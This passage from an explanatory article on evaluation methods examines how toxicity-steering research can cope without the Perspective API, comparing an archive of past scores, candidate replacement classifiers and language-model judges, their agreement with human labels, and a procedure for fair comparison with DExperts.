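To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues sent 77 public datasets to Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They obtained scores for 5,897,618 of 6,162,826 texts. Most of the others were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text, their archive gives the general toxicity score, five more specific scores and the time of the request. Perspective does not report its version number, so the time is the only indication of which version produced a score.

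The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, partly to respect the datasets' licences, so users have to match the scores to the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

It has several uses for research on steering:

- Measuring drift: RealToxicityPrompts now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026, so researchers can see which texts changed and when.
- Checking a dataset: anyone can find out whether a text that an older paper counted as toxic still scored as toxic in 2026.
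- Testing a replacement: developers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective.

Researchers cannot use the archive to recover the version of the scoring service used to evaluate DExperts in 2021. If a 2026 score differs from a published one, the service may have been updated, and the archive is not enough to tell whether the original researchers made a mistake.

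An archive of Perspective scores cannot cover text generated after it was compiled. Researchers could train a model on the archived scores to imitate Perspective, but the model's accuracy on the output of a new steering method would be uncertain, because strong steering tends to select text that classifiers misjudge.

The datasets include 440 texts from the PPLM experiments but no DExperts output. An older collection, Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, partly fills this gap. It contains the public data from the 2023 rescoring study, with folders for DExperts, UDDIA, HELM and RealToxicityPrompts. Those scores allow comparisons among older methods, but nobody can score a new method on the same scale after the closure.

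### What a successor would need

Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements from Perspective's failures. The first five are technical and the others concern governance.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Every result names a fixed version that others can use again |
| Validity | The developers state what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable |
| Contextuality | The tool can take into account who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
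| Uncertainty | The score reflects how far people agree about a text |
| Multilinguality | The developers test and report accuracy for each language |
| Independence | No company controls the tool, and it does not grade models it helped to train |
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the weights, training data and annotation instructions |
| Legitimacy | Affected communities help to define toxicity |
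| Accountability | Independent auditors publish the errors they find and how the maintainers respond |
| Sustainability | Several institutions pay for it, so one can leave without ending the service |

Some of these requirements conflict. Judging a comment in context requires collecting information about its author and target, which can compromise their privacy, and publishing details about annotators can expose the annotators too. The team names privacy and long-term funding as the main obstacles but does not estimate the cost.

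They point to existing institutions as models. For example, Meta created Dynabench, a platform for testing AI systems, and handed it to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

#### The available replacements

The main candidates to replace the scoring service are Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation endpoint (an online service that checks text for harmful content), guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, and general language models prompted to rate toxicity.

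| Tool | Openness | Versioning | Definition of toxicity | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Closed | Changes without notice | Jigsaw's | 18 |
| Detoxify | Open | Users can keep a fixed copy | Inherited from Jigsaw's competitions | 7 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Closed, free to use | The model behind the name can change | 13 fixed categories of harm | Nearly 40 |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open weights | Users can keep a fixed copy, but the prompt matters too | Set by a written policy in the prompt | Vary by version |
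| Language models as judges | Open or closed | Fixed only if users keep the weights and prompt | Set by the prompt | Vary by model |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both their reproducibility and validity requirements. Much of the problem with guard models is how people use them. A researcher can make the result repeatable by saving the weights and publishing the exact prompt, with a definition of toxicity in it. Checking whether the model applies that definition accurately still requires human labels.

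*TriEval* (2026), a tool for testing language models, uses a language model as a judge because Perspective can change between versions. But a judge that runs on a company's servers can also change without notice or disappear. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend open models with clear version numbers and ask researchers to publish the prompts and settings of any judge they use.

### How well do the replacements agree with Perspective and with people?

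Detoxify probably comes closest to Perspective's scores. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) used both to score text from a steered version of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found a correlation of 0.91. That result covers only one steering setting on one model. The two classifiers also share much of their origin, so their agreement does not show that either is right. Even with a correlation this high, two classifiers can still lead to different conclusions. For example, TIDE's lead over RAD on GPT-2 large mostly disappeared when Detoxify scored the texts.

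#### Perspective is a low bar on difficult text

Several recent studies found that other classifiers match human labels better than Perspective does. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, labelled 4,308 posts about video games from Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo. Most of the communities they studied discuss otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. The table shows F1 scores.

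| Classifier | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as judge | 0.15 | 0.08 |

A more capable model is not necessarily better at identifying toxic text. GPT-4o did much worse than its smaller version. On Reddit, 90% of the posts it flagged were toxic, but it found only 10% of the toxic posts.

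The comparison favours the language models in one respect, because the researchers chose the models' prompt by testing alternatives and included five examples in it. Perspective received only the posts, though the researchers chose the score threshold that suited it best. The annotators also used a narrower definition of toxicity than Perspective's, under which swearing or strong dissatisfaction alone did not make criticism of a game toxic.

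*Optimus* (2025) reports a smaller gap between the two commercial services. Average F1 was 70% for Perspective, 74.5% for OpenAI's endpoint and 90.3% for a classifier fine-tuned from Llama 2 Chat. The researchers developed the Llama classifier themselves, so an independent test might be less favourable to it.

*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) compared how language models and people rated posts about US immigration on a scale, instead of with yes-or-no labels. The correlation with human ratings was 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and 0.72 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's weights are public, so a researcher can keep using the same version with little loss of agreement compared with GPT-4.1 nano.

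Results also depend on the language. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) tested ways of grading rewritten, less toxic text in nine languages. A dedicated toxicity classifier beat all the language-model judges only in Chinese, and its scores correlated poorly with human ratings in the other languages.

#### The choice of judge changes the toxicity rate

Two classifiers can be equally accurate overall and still give very different toxicity rates. Mendu and colleagues compared Perspective and Llama Guard 3 on a test set that OpenAI had labelled for several kinds of harm. Both had an F1 score of 0.66. Perspective found 55% of the harmful texts, and 82% of the texts it flagged were harmful. Llama Guard found 81% of the harmful texts, but only 56% of those it flagged were harmful, so it must have flagged more than twice as many texts as Perspective. Changing Llama Guard's prompt raised its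 F1 score to between 0.68 and 0.70, so the results also depend on how the prompt is worded.

The differences are even larger among general language models. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models Perspective's definition of toxicity and the same 766 Reddit posts about AI. People had judged 112 of the posts (15%) toxic. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

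| Judge | Toxic posts found | Flags that were correct | Kappa | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 38% | 73% | 0.45 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 73% | 0.72 | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 50% | 0.58 | 29% |

The same posts would seem almost four times as toxic with GPT-5-mini as the judge as with GLM-4-32B. The best judge agreed with the final human labels about as well as the annotators had agreed with one another. On posts from the more heated communities, kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 before the annotators discussed their differences.

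False alarms are a particular problem for toxicity probability, which counts a prompt if even one of its 25 continuations is flagged as toxic. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless posts. If it erred independently at the same rate on generated text, it would flag at least one of 25 harmless continuations for 72% of prompts. Harmless continuations of ordinary prompts are probably easier to judge than posts from angry forums, so the share of prompts affected should be lower. Researchers who replace Perspective with a judge should measure its false alarms on generated text before using this metric, or report the average share of toxic continuations instead.

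### Comparing a new method with DExperts after 2026

A researcher who develops a new steering method in 2027 cannot usefully compare its score from another classifier with DExperts' published 0.314 or 0.128. But DExperts' text is still available, because Liu and colleagues published their continuations, and so are the small models that produced it. A fair comparison could work as follows:

1. Take the published DExperts and GPT-2 continuations, or generate new ones with the released models.
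2. Generate text with the new method from the same base model and prompts, with the same length, sampling settings and number of continuations.
3. Score all the texts with one fixed version of an open classifier.
4. Repeat the scoring with a classifier that does not share its training data, to see whether the order of the methods holds.
5. Ask people to compare a sample, including texts that both classifiers score as harmless.
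6. Publish the texts, the classifier versions and any prompts, so that others can rescore everything later.

Detoxify is convenient for the third step because its scores are close to Perspective's. A language model given an explicit definition of toxicity would be more independent for the fourth step, although its training data may also include Jigsaw's public comments.

This procedure works only for methods whose text or code is available. If a team published neither, its Perspective scores will be the only record of how toxic its output was, and no one will be able to score a new method the same way to compare the two. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to treat scores for unreleased text as outdated.
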